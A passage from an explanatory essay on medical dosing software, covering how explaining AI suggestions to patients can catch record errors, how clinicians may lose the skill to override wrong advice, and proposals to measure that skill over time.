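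There may also be a practical benefit, because patients know many of the facts missing from their records, like the woman in Boston who spotted the wrong drug on her visit summary. A general notice that the clinic uses AI would not have helped her. It might well help to say, "The computer suggests a higher dose because your blood pressure is high on 5 mg. Are you taking it every day?", which takes a few seconds. This approach would be easy to test in a randomised trial, with the number of corrected medication lists as the first outcome.

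### Losing the skill to disagree

Overrides protect patients only while clinicians can judge the advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes the general point that human oversight isn't enough if clinicians can't reliably detect errors or don't have time to look for them. A doctor who has approved doses recommended by software for five years may have both problems.

The effect could be large enough to reverse the earlier calculation. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, following wrong advice does ten units of harm, and needlessly rejecting right advice does one. If clinicians reject 92% of wrong advice and 29% of right advice, their overrides prevent 46 units of harm and cause about 28 for every 100 recommendations. If they lose skill and catch only half of the wrong advice, they prevent 25 and still cause 28. The overrides would then do slightly more harm than good,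 even though the hospital's policy and software had not changed.

It is unclear whether this happens, or how quickly. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills. Most of the Taiwanese kidney specialists feared that younger colleagues would come to depend on the dosing software. Neither that fear nor the worse results at the Spanish dialysis clinics during their six months without software measures a loss of skill. The clinics' results have other plausible causes.

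Officers in the Kenyan rollout, however, seem to have learned from the alerts. Feedback on a plan the officer has already made may teach more than a ready-made dose she only has to approve. If so, asking clinicians for their own answer first could protect their skills as well as reduce deference, but nobody seems to have followed clinicians long enough to find out.

A hospital could measure the change by giving staff 20 written cases once a year, some without advice, some with good advice and some with bad, and comparing the results with those from before the launch. A year-to-year fall in scores on similar cases would be a warning. Junior staff who joined after the launch need particular attention, because they may never have learned to set the dose without help. They will also be the ones on duty if the software has to be switched off at night.
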